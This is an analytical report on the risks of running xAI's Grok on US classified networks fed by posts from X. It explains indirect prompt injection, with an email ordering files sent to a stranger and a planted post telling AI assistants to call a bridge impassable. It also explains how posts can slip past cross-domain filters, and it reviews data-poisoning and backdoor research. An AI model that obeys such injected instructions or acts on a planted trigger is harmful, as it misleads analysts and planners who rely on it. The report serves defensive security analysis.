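# Security risks of running a frontier chatbot on classified government networks with a live social-media feed

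## How can public posts reach a chatbot on a network cut off from the internet?

The US Defense Department has agreed with SpaceX to run the company's AI on networks that hold military secrets. SpaceX's AI arm, xAI, develops the chatbot Grok and sells it with live search of X, a social network where almost anyone can post, including foreign intelligence officers.

The agreement appears in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release that lists eight companies and does not mention X. (The department has called itself the War Department since a 2025 executive order, but Congress has not changed its legal name.) No public document known so far shows a live stream of X posts entering a classified network, which is a government network approved to hold secret information and kept separate from the public internet. Such a network still routinely takes in software, documents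 and data from outside, and any of these can contain a post.

### What a chatbot reads

Grok is a large language model, a program that reads text and produces text in reply. Its answers depend on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. To train the model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, has the model predict it piece by piece, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The weights stop changing when training ends. They are stored in a file that an engineer can install on any computer powerful enough to run the model, including one with no network connection.

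The context is the text the model reads while it produces one answer. It begins with the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the user's request and any outside material the surrounding software has found. Finding and inserting that material is called retrieval. The model writes a search request in an agreed format, and a separate, ordinary program runs the search and pastes the results into the context for the model to continue from. A live feed supplies public posts this way as they appear, through searches or a continuous stream. Search is one example of a tool, and a model that can act through tools, whether by searching, editing files or sending messages, is an agent.

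All this text reaches the model as one sequence, which causes much of the security risk. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains an order to forward every file to a stranger. The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from the email's order. If it obeys the email, the result is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in retrieved material as if its user had given them.

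Attackers can also target the model's weights through data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as they wish. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker may also simply post something false and hope the model repeats it. Because none of these attacks involves stealing information, public posts primarily threaten its integrity (protection against corruption) rather than its confidentiality (protection against disclosure).

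### Classified networks and their edges

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists three main levels of US government secrets: confidential, secret and top secret. The military keeps different levels on different networks, with unclassified work on NIPRNet, secret material on SIPRNet and top secret material on JWICS. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Defense Department briefing, treats the main networks as separate security domains, each with a single security level, its own policy and one authority.

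Cloud services have their own scale, the Impact Level (IL). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that IL5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Grok became available at that level on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, on August 31, 2026. IL6 covers Secret data, and officials use IL7 for more sensitive classified systems. Usage varies somewhat, though. Martin places both IL6 and IL7 no higher than Secret, which leaves it unclear why both would be needed. The SpaceX agreement covers IL6 and IL7.

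Strictly, an air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks, though journalists and officials tend to call all classified networks air-gapped. People move files across an air gap by hand, on discs or thumb drives. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that a stand-alone network's security comes "possibly at the expense of utility". Its users still need data, and its software still needs updates. The guide warns that routine maintenance can compromise an isolated network, and that anyone who passes a thumb drive between two systems has in effect bridged the gap.

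Many classified networks are separate networks that allow controlled transfers of data. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS were linked to the public internet, though by "only the thinnest of connections". The usual link between such networks is a cross-domain solution, a controlled device or service that checks data and passes it between networks of different classification. Adam compares this to opening doors that normally stay shut, whereas an ordinary office firewall closes doors that normally stand open.

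Many of these systems contain a data diode, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), requires government bodies to fit a diode in one-way gateways between networks of different classification. Between Confidential and unclassified networks, the diode must be a high-assurance model. Where data must flow both ways, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends physically separate upward and downward paths, commonly with a diode in each.

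A third arrangement is a classified cloud region, in which a commercial provider runs data centres for classified customers, separate from its public cloud. The customer's software, including any chatbot, runs on the provider's machines. The term describes where the computers are and who operates them, but not what data may enter. Adam notes that cloud companies under government contract already run cross-domain services, and that officials are pushing agencies to replace their local installations with shared ones. The company that hosts a model could therefore also run the service that brings outside data to it.

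### Five routes for a post

The slowest route is through training. The developer collects a post from X along with many others, filters the collection and trains the model on it, and the post changes the model's weights by a tiny amount. Months later, an engineer transfers the finished weights to the classified network. The post can then affect the chatbot without an internet connection, because its contribution is already in the weights. The post's author has very little control over this process, because the developer decides whether to keep the post and how heavily to sample it, and the government decides when to install the new version.

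A post that shapes a model's weights gives its author lasting influence, because nobody can delete it from the weights the way one deletes a file. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, then retrain or replace the model. Inspecting the weights file before it enters the network does little to help. A scanner can confirm that the file has the right format and comes from the right company, but it cannot determine from billions of numbers how the model will answer a particular question. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the general point that confidence in any such check falls as the data grow more complex, and few files are harder to interpret than model weights.

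A system with an internet connection can pick up a post within seconds. When a user asks about an event, the model writes a search query, the search program returns matching posts, and the model reads them and answers. An attacker controls the post's exact wording and timing, and only needs the search to return it. The effect normally ends with the conversation, unless somebody saves the answer. An unclassified platform such as GenAI.mil could work this way.

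The same set-up fits a classified network badly because a query has to go out before the posts can come in. Anyone who sees a query about a particular ship or village learns that someone with a clearance is interested in it. An agency would need an outbound path and a way of approving each query for release. Adam describes an alternative that the US government already uses widely, the access type of cross-domain solution. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements to a less classified computer and sends back a picture of that computer's screen. An analyst at a classified desk could use a connected chatbot this way, and the posts would stay on the unclassified side until the analyst copied something across. The Australian Signals Directorate lists copying and pasting, where a system allows it, among the ways users put information in the wrong place.

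An agency that wanted X posts on a classified network would probably copy the feed into that network. A collector on the unclassified side receives the posts and converts them to a standard format. A cross-domain solution inspects them and sends them through a one-way diode. A database on the classified side stores and indexes them, and the chatbot searches that database instead of X, so no queries leave the network. The Australian Signals Directorate describes bulk import of operational data into a classified network as an ordinary use of cross-domain solutions, so the engineering would be familiar whether or not anyone has built such a link for X.

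When a user deletes a post from X, or X removes it as a fake, the copy in the classified archive behind the diode remains available unless the operator also sends the deletion across.

People can also bring posts onto the network. For example, an analyst on an unclassified machine saves a web page or writes a briefing that quotes several posts, moves the file by an approved transfer or on a disc, and uploads it to the classified chatbot for a summary. The analyst's selection filters out a good deal, but it depends on whether a post looks relevant and credible, and an attacker can write posts that look both. The document may then stay in a shared folder for years, and colleagues may copy it into their own documents.

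The longest route runs through other software. For example, a monitoring tool on an unclassified network might detect a burst of posts about an explosion at a port, and a language model might turn them into a paragraph. An officer puts the paragraph into a daily summary, the summary is sent to the classified network, and the classified chatbot retrieves it. The chatbot is then using a government report whose text doesn't show that its only basis was a few dozen anonymous accounts. According to the War Department, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil within five months of its launch. The number that read public posts is unknown, but if even a small share do, their output could reach the classified network without any link between the two chatbots.

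The table compares the routes. Its entries follow from how each one works and are not measurements.

| Route | Delay | Attacker's control | Persistence | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, then imported weights | Months | Low; the developer selects and filters the data | Until a new model replaces the old one | Hard; retrain or replace the model |
| Live search from a connected system | Seconds to minutes | High over wording and timing; the search ranking decides what surfaces | Usually one conversation | Easy; switch off search or block the account |
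| One-way transfer into a classified copy of the feed | Minutes to hours | High over wording, less over what the collector keeps | As long as the archive holds the post | Moderate; purge the archive from inside |
| Documents that analysts carry or paste across | Hours to days | Low to moderate; a person chooses the material | As long as the file stays in storage | Moderate to hard; find every copy |
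| Reports that other systems wrote from posts | Hours to weeks | Low over wording, moderate over the claim itself | Long; later reports may repeat the claim | Hard; the trail to the post may have vanished |

Control over wording matters most to an attacker who wants to insert an instruction, because a paraphrase may destroy it. A false claim is more likely to survive paraphrasing. It can remain intact after two summaries, and it tends to look more credible after each one.

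### What a cross-domain solution inspects

According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a cross-domain solution blocks everything by default and lets through only data that match rules set in advance. A post bound for the classified network can be treated as a small record with fields for the author, the time and the text. The system confirms that the record comes from the expected collector and matches a schema, which describes a valid record, with a date in the date field and no unexpected fields. It also scans for known malware, checks the classification label to confirm that the destination may hold the material, and raises an alarm if traffic suddenly jumps. With complicated formats such as word-processor files, it also takes the file apart, discards whatever does not belong to the format, and builds a clean version. The CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity,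 lists similar checks for a US military transfer system called ISSE, covering viruses, malicious code, file type, digital signatures and keywords.

Suppose the text field falsely says that a certain bridge is impassable for heavy vehicles until Friday. The record passes the checks because it has the right fields, a valid label and a known origin, and contains no code. A sentence telling any AI assistant reading the thread to describe the bridge as impassable would also pass, because a file scanner treats it as ordinary text. Converting the file to another format does not help. The guide recommends conversion because it changes the underlying bytes while leaving the content "semantically equivalent", so the harmful meaning survives.

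That last step is an inference. The Australian guide, which the agency last updated in 2021, does not discuss language models, and the filter rules on US classified networks are not public. An operator could add checks on meaning. The guide calls for a security policy that covers the content of information as well as its format, and it allows for human reviewers. But in a passage on exports, it warns that people are poor at spotting hidden content without technical help and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent, as it would in a social-media feed. Keyword filters can stop crude commands, but an attacker can rephrase the commands to get past them.

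A stricter operator could ban free text and admit only fixed fields, such as the number of posts about a place in each hour, because a number can't carry a hidden instruction. An attacker with enough accounts could still inflate the count, and the agency would lose the content of the posts, which is presumably what it wanted. More generally, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects the idea that a single box between two networks can eliminate risk.

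### Rules for secrets and rules for trust

Military computer security developed around preventing leaks, as its best-known model shows. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began to give "security" and "compromise" precise mathematical meanings. The model now named after Bell and LaPadula gives every program and file a secrecy level and imposes two main rules. A program may not read a file above its own level ("no reading up") or write to a file below its own level ("no writing down"). Without the second rule, a program with Secret clearance could read a Secret file and copy its contents into an unclassified one, through malice or a bug.

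Write L for the secrecy level, and suppose that program *p* reads file *a* and then writes to file *b*. The rules require

L(*a*) ≤ L(*p*) ≤ L(*b*),

and so L(*a*) can never exceed L(*b*). Information may stay at its level or rise, but it cannot sink. A post on X sits at the very bottom of this scale. A Secret-level chatbot may read as many as it likes without breaking either rule.

Kenneth Biba turned the inequalities round. His model, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that the research organisation prepared for the US Air Force, grades programs and files by how far one can trust them. In its strict form a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself and may not write to anything more trustworthy. With I for the integrity level, the condition becomes

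I(*a*) ≥ I(*p*) ≥ I(*b*),

and now it is corruption that cannot climb. A milder version, the low-water-mark policy, allows the program to read poor material but marks it down afterwards, so that its new level is the lower of I(*p*) and I(*a*). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) carries this over to AI agents: an agent that has read untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level and may no longer authorise an action that demands a high one.

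Suppose a Secret-level agent reads a post about a bridge and then changes the bridge's status on a Secret map that convoy planners use. Bell and LaPadula's rules permit both steps because the information moves from a lower level into a Secret file and no secret leaks. Biba's strict rules forbid the agent from reading the post, and the low-water-mark version forbids it from then changing the map.

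If an organisation enforced both models at once and graded trust exactly as it grades secrecy, with Top Secret at the top of both scales, the two conditions together would require L(*a*) = L(*b*), and nothing could pass between levels in either direction. This would keep public posts out of the classified network, but it would also block useful information such as weather forecasts. Working networks therefore make exceptions, and their security depends largely on the checks that data must pass to qualify for one.

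The Australian Signals Directorate names integrity as a security objective, and the first threat it lists is someone on the less trusted side getting malicious content through to the more trusted side. But its controls against that threat mostly target malware and malformed files or check who sent them. The diode is the clearest example of this mismatch. Pointed upward, it satisfies Bell and LaPadula's rules because nothing can come back down, but it points the wrong way under Biba's integrity rules because everything it carries moves from a less trusted place to a more trusted one.

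### Agent.btz, 2008

Outside material has already reached US military networks that were thought to be sealed. In 2008, classified networks were infected by Agent.btz, a worm, or program that copies itself from machine to machine. "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said of the incident (Garamone, *Lynn*, 2010).

*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes how a worm reached classified US networks, based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew the operation. In October 2008, National Security Agency analysts noticed a signal from inside a classified network, where a program was trying to contact its creator. The worm had infected both SIPRNet and JWICS. Someone in Afghanistan had probably used a thumb drive in an infected computer at an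 internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. Every drive later plugged into that machine picked up a copy and carried it to the next computer. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) instead places the first infection at a base in the Middle East. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that introduced the worm.

The Pentagon banned thumb drives in November 2008, over the protests of field officers who relied on them for combat imagery. It did not relax the ban until February 2010. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, by Shachtman's account. The head of US Strategic Command tried for more than a month to find out how many computers the military had on its network, without getting an answer.

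Who sent the worm remains in dispute. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and many officials suspected Russia, which denied it. Some of the officers who fought the infection told Shachtman that they had never seen proof that a foreign government was behind it, and the worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had given its lowest risk rating. If the sceptics are right, the case is if anything more worrying as a guide to how public posts could spread, because a common worm reached a Top Secret network without anyone aiming it there.

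The separation seems to have kept data from getting out. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence emerged that the worm had reached its controllers or delivered secret documents to anyone, and Shachtman cites the limited internet connections as one reason theft would have been difficult.

Agent.btz differs from a misleading public post in two ways. It was code, so the military could fight it by banning drives or switching off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from them, but these measures don't stop a misleading paragraph in a briefing. Agent.btz also had to receive a reply from outside the network before it could steal a file, whereas a misleading post causes harm once an analyst inside the network reads the chatbot's answer and believes it.

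## What has the US government deployed, and does the X stream reach classified networks?

By June 2026 a version of Grok was operating inside the US military's classified systems, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief. The Pentagon had also promised its staff access to X, but only on an unclassified platform. Most of the evidence on both points comes from press releases, sales pages and a court filing, all written by people with reasons to make Grok sound important, so small differences in wording matter.

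### From contract to classified networks

xAI's military business began with a contract worth up to $200 million, which the company announced on July 14, 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). In its own announcement, xAI (2025) offered government customers its commercial Grok models, custom versions for national security work, and models "soon available in classified and other restricted environments". The company did not mention X.

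In September 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, offered Grok to civilian agencies for 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). Carahsoft, a reseller, describes the chatbot as "integrated with real-time data from X" on its page for federal buyers, *The Highest-Impact AI Solutions for Federal Customers*.

On December 22, 2025, the Department of War and xAI each announced that Grok would join the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. The department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target. Both that announcement and xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) promised users "real-time global insights from the X platform". xAI also described a separate partnership to supply models for classified work.

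In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would go live inside the department that month and that leading AI models would "very soon" be on "every unclassified and classified network", Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reported. He also promised to open military and intelligence data to AI systems, but in the reported remarks he did not mention feeding them posts from X.

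xAI then signed an agreement for classified use, which a Defense official confirmed on February 23 to the reporters of Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, and the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use". Neither side has published the agreement.

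The May 1 agreements with SpaceX and seven other companies specified the network levels, IL6 and IL7. (Official and company documents also refer to xAI as Starshield AI or SpaceXSI.) The War Department wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities", so the announcement is better evidence that they have permission to deploy than that a system is already working.

Grok reached GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified platform, on August 31, seven months after the January date Hegseth had set. The Department of War counted more than 1.7 million people who had used the site by then. Axios had reported in February that Grok was available on unclassified military systems, but a Pentagon spokesman said that same week that its launch on GenAI.mil was still to come. Axios may have been referring to smaller deployments.

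The military therefore had Grok in classified work at least two months before most of its staff could use the chatbot on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had promised X access for the GenAI.mil version, which came later.

### The Stanley declaration

The most detailed account of Grok's classified role comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of illegally running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centres in and around Memphis. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. Stanley said in a sworn statement supporting the request that Grok "provides critical support" for the military, Mississippi Today reported in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

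In the declaration, quoted by The Debrief, Stanley wrote that the department "currently relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, known as the Grok Gov Model. He said the model is used inside Maven Smart System, where it supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Maven is a Palantir product that draws on satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified data. According to newspaper reports summarised by The Decoder, Maven suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war and ranked them by importance. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a list of other functions, including military planning, report writing, logistics forecasts and analysis of an adversary's positions.

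The word "derivatives" matters for the training route because a classified model derived from the commercial one probably inherits much of what that model learned, including from X. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, Stanley also argued that the military's tools would suffer if the model could not be "deployed, refined, and upgraded". That implies that classified networks would keep receiving new weights. None of the quoted passages explains how xAI makes the derivatives or which training data it leaves out.

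Stanley listed Grok among four proprietary models "capable of supporting national security applications", and xAI among three providers "equipped to sustain mission-critical operations across Secret and Top-Secret classified networks". Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* also found both numbers in the Justice Department's memo. The figure for classified networks is therefore three. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* describes Grok as one of four models supporting operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, but it seems to have combined the two statements. Anthropic may account for the difference between the counts, since the Pentagon was removing Claude at the time, but the quoted passages do not name the other providers.

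Six weeks before Stanley's statement, eight companies had agreed to work at IL6 and IL7. Yet Stanley counted only three providers as ready for such operations, because of "the enormous resources required for initial certification". Some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, which may explain part of the gap. Still, signing an agreement in May did not mean that a company's model was in use on a Secret network. There is stronger evidence that Grok is in use. "Equipped" describes only capability, but Stanley also swore that the department currently relies on the model, and the natural reading is that Grok runs at both levels.

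Stanley's claim about Iran is harder to accept in the form most newspapers gave it. He wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is Maven Smart System) let US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model". He was probably describing the first days of the war, which began on February 28, 2026, because US forces had already hit more than 2,000 targets by March 5, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

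The Guardian and the Washington Post, covering those days, both reported that Maven used a different model, Claude. On March 7 a New York Times article, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), listed xAI among the companies whose models were "not yet used on classified systems". *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), published the same day, reported that the Pentagon had brought xAI "into the classified fold" while still using Anthropic's technology in the war. Both March 7 accounts can be true if xAI had authorisation but no working deployment.

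Stanley's sentence does not strictly contradict any of this, because it is about Maven's workflows, which could have run on Claude in early March and on Grok by the time Stanley wrote in June. Several reporters removed the ambiguity by making Grok the subject. Fields wrote that the chatbot "enabled" the strikes. The Debrief described Grok as firing the missiles, which nothing in the quoted passages supports.

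Grok may also have been in use already without the newspapers' sources knowing. The xAI agreement became public five days before the war, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes. Certification takes far longer by Stanley's own account, although xAI had been promising classified models since the previous July. Alternatively, the military may have run both models in different parts of Maven.

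No public document settles which of these accounts is right. Reporting from the time makes it more likely that Claude was the main language model in the opening strikes, and Stanley was writing to help xAI keep its power supply. Crediting the strikes to either chatbot would be an exaggeration. Defense One (2026) reported in March that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system, and Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets. The sworn, present-tense statement that the military relies on Grok is much firmer than the claim about those 96 hours.

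### Where the documents mention X

The evidence on X is more limited. The closest public link between X and classified work is SpaceXSI's government sales page, which advertised both in November 2026. The table lists it alongside the earlier documents.

| Document | Setting | Wording on X |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, July 2025 | Government generally, with classified use "soon" | None |
| Department of War, December 2025 | GenAI.mil at IL5 | "real-time global insights from the X platform" |
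| xAI, December 2025, on its government platform | Defense Department users; IL5 | "unique access" to the same insights |
| xAI, December 2025, on frontline and classified work | "the warfighter"; classified workloads | "real-time insights", with no source named |
| War Department, May 2026 | IL6 and IL7 | None |
| Stanley, June 2026, as quoted in the press | Secret and Top Secret; Maven | None |
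| Department of War, August 2026 | GenAI.mil at IL5 | None |
| SpaceXSI, November 2026 | Government generally | Search across "the web, X, and news sources" |

xAI's December statement is the easiest to misread. After promising X access to users of its government platform, the company began a new paragraph about bringing "real-time insights directly to the warfighter", and in the next sentence offered models for "classified operational workloads". A reader who joins the paragraphs gets X posts on a classified network. But xAI named no source for the warfighter's insights, which could equally come from drones or military reports, and it went on to call the two arrangements "two new partnerships".

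"Insights" could mean that staff can search the posts themselves, or that they receive alerts or summaries, which would give an attacker less control over the wording.

The August launch announcement lists reasoning modes, workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", but doesn't mention X access. The Pentagon's news service repeated the list the next day in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, again without X. xAI or the Pentagon may have dropped X access or postponed it. They may also have included it without mentioning it, which seems less likely because in December the Pentagon had called the same feature "a decisive information advantage". The department's companion announcement for ChatGPT includes a promise of "additional features sequenced over time", but the Grok announcement does not. Nobody has publicly confirmed that X access arrived,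 even on the unclassified platform.

On its government page, xAI advertises search of X under "Real-time intelligence" and, separately, analysis "across classified and unclassified environments" under "Frontier reasoning". xAI addresses the page to many kinds of government buyers and does not promise every feature in every setting. Live search also sends queries outside the network, so an operator would have to rebuild the feature for a classified network, and neither xAI nor the Pentagon has described doing so.

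Stanley also wrote in his declaration that the Grok Gov Model has features "found in no other frontier" model, but the quoted passages do not identify them. They could include X data, the most obvious thing that xAI has and its rivals lack, but the list of military functions that Fields quotes includes nothing like a social-media feed.

The record establishes that xAI sells both X search and classified deployment, and that the Pentagon wanted X data for at least some of its staff. It doesn't establish whether anyone has combined the two products on a classified network. The Pentagon would have little reason to announce such a link and could forbid xAI to mention it, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about classified systems. It is stronger evidence about GenAI.mil, whose features the department was trying to advertise.

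### Warnings from inside the government

Officials in several agencies had doubts about Grok before the Pentagon cleared it for classified work. Most of what the public knows about these doubts comes from one Wall Street Journal article, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources.

The earliest warning came from a classified review of several language models by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, in November 2024. The NSA concluded that Grok had particular security concerns that others, including Claude, did not. People familiar with the review told the newspaper that this conclusion deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, but they did not say what the concerns were. The review predates Grok 4, which was xAI's newest model when the company won the Pentagon contract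 in July 2025, so some of the problems may have gone and others may have appeared by the time of the classified agreement.

A GSA team studying AI sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures. This is the best documented of the warnings because the newspaper quotes a sentence from the report. The team wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok complied too readily with instructions when an operator had not added protections. The agency kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try different models, largely because of safety concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. In the weeks before the article appeared, GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo to the site anyway. They did, but the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

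Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that circulated internal memos describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether it met government ethics and standards. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he was concerned that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the newspaper asked for comment, he pointed to a LinkedIn post praising the team and neither confirmed nor denied that account.

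During the Biden administration, the office that later gave xAI its contract declined to pursue Grok, partly because officials found it difficult to trace the sources of the model's training data. Without knowing those sources, an agency has no good way to check whether a hostile government contributed some of the data, including through public posts. Officials also thought xAI had done too little red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

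People who had reviewed Grok "in the government setting" said recent testing showed it to be more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning". The newspaper defined this as an attack in which "manipulated, biased or inaccurate data corrupts the underlying data sets".

That definition is too broad to show what the testers did. It fits an attacker who plants posts in xAI's training data, which is what data poisoning usually means. It could also fit one who puts false documents in a database that a finished model searches, or perhaps one who fills X with lies for a live search to find. These attacks call for different defences. Reviewers who receive a finished model cannot easily test the first kind, because they would need to retrain the model with the planted data and compare the results. They can easily give it misleading documents and see whether its answers rely on them. The tests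 may therefore have measured how easily false material in its context misleads the model, although this is a guess. The claim is a reason to run a public test but cannot replace one, because the testers have published no data and the article does not identify them, the version of Grok they used or the models they compared it with.

The replies did not address any of this. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency evaluates models rigorously through "a comprehensive internal review process" and had followed its procedures in this case. Elon Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper. The newspaper also reported that some officials saw a use for Grok's character because it was good at playing an adversary in war games.

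Pentagon leaders take the general threat of poisoned models seriously. Ma reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, worried on a podcast in March 2026 that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored its instructions. Michael, who was explaining the break with Anthropic, was describing sabotage by someone inside an AI company, whereas the weakness the anonymous reviewers claim, on the usual meaning of the term, could be exploited by outsiders without access to the company's systems.

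### Senator Warren's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the xAI contract in September 2025 after Grok produced antisemitic content (Senator Warren's office, 2026). On March 15, 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the classified agreement and asked for a reply by March 30. She requested a copy of the agreement and asked how the Pentagon plans to integrate Grok into classified systems and what safeguards protect the model from "data poisoning attacks". She also asked whether the Pentagon required fixes for the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and whether it had put Grok through its usual testing before use.

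In her letter, Warren cites The Wall Street Journal for both the NSA review and the claim that Grok is easy to poison. She adds no new source for either, so the letter is not independent evidence for that claim. She does not ask whether X posts would enter a classified network, though a full answer on integration would have to cover it.

In a letter dated July 6, 2026, Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the May contracts beyond their permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and how xAI's February terms differed from the ones in May. She also asked how the department checks targeting information produced by AI and how it compares the accuracy of rival models. She did not repeat her earlier question about data poisoning. The deadline was July 20, and as of early December no reply to either letter was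 publicly known.

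## Can outsiders corrupt the model through the posts it is trained on?

Senator Warren asked the Pentagon what protects Grok from data poisoning. The question matters most for an isolated network, because even a complete air gap does not keep out corruption that is already in the model's weights.

### How a post changes the weights

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which uses most of the data, the model learns to predict text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually by combining fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks.

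At each step of pre-training, the software takes a batch of B documents. For each one it computes *d*, the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the document becomes easier to predict. It then applies the average of these nudges, scaled by a small number η called the learning rate:

new weights = old weights + η × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_B) / B.

A poisoned document supplies one *d* and has almost no effect on its own. The effect grows if other poisoned documents shift the model in the same direction and clean documents do not counteract them. How much clean text counteracts them depends on what the attacker wants.

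A few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, plausibly because almost no clean text contradicts the planted association if the trigger is a string that appears nowhere else. An attacker who wants to shift a belief needs the model to favour a claim whenever the subject comes up, without a trigger, so the planted text competes with all the other training text on that subject. Lowering the model's general quality would take far more bad text, and the developer would see the decline in routine tests, so it is the least useful result for a spy.

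### The 250-document experiment

Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could get text into training data. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion weights. The effects of three of their four attacks remained measurable after post-training, and an attack that made the model useless when triggered needed only 0.001%.

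If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the threat to large models would look remote, because even 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens, more than anyone could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model read 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

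Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

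exp(−(1/T) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger. A perplexity increase of 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

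The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests. In one, the team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. In the other, it fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

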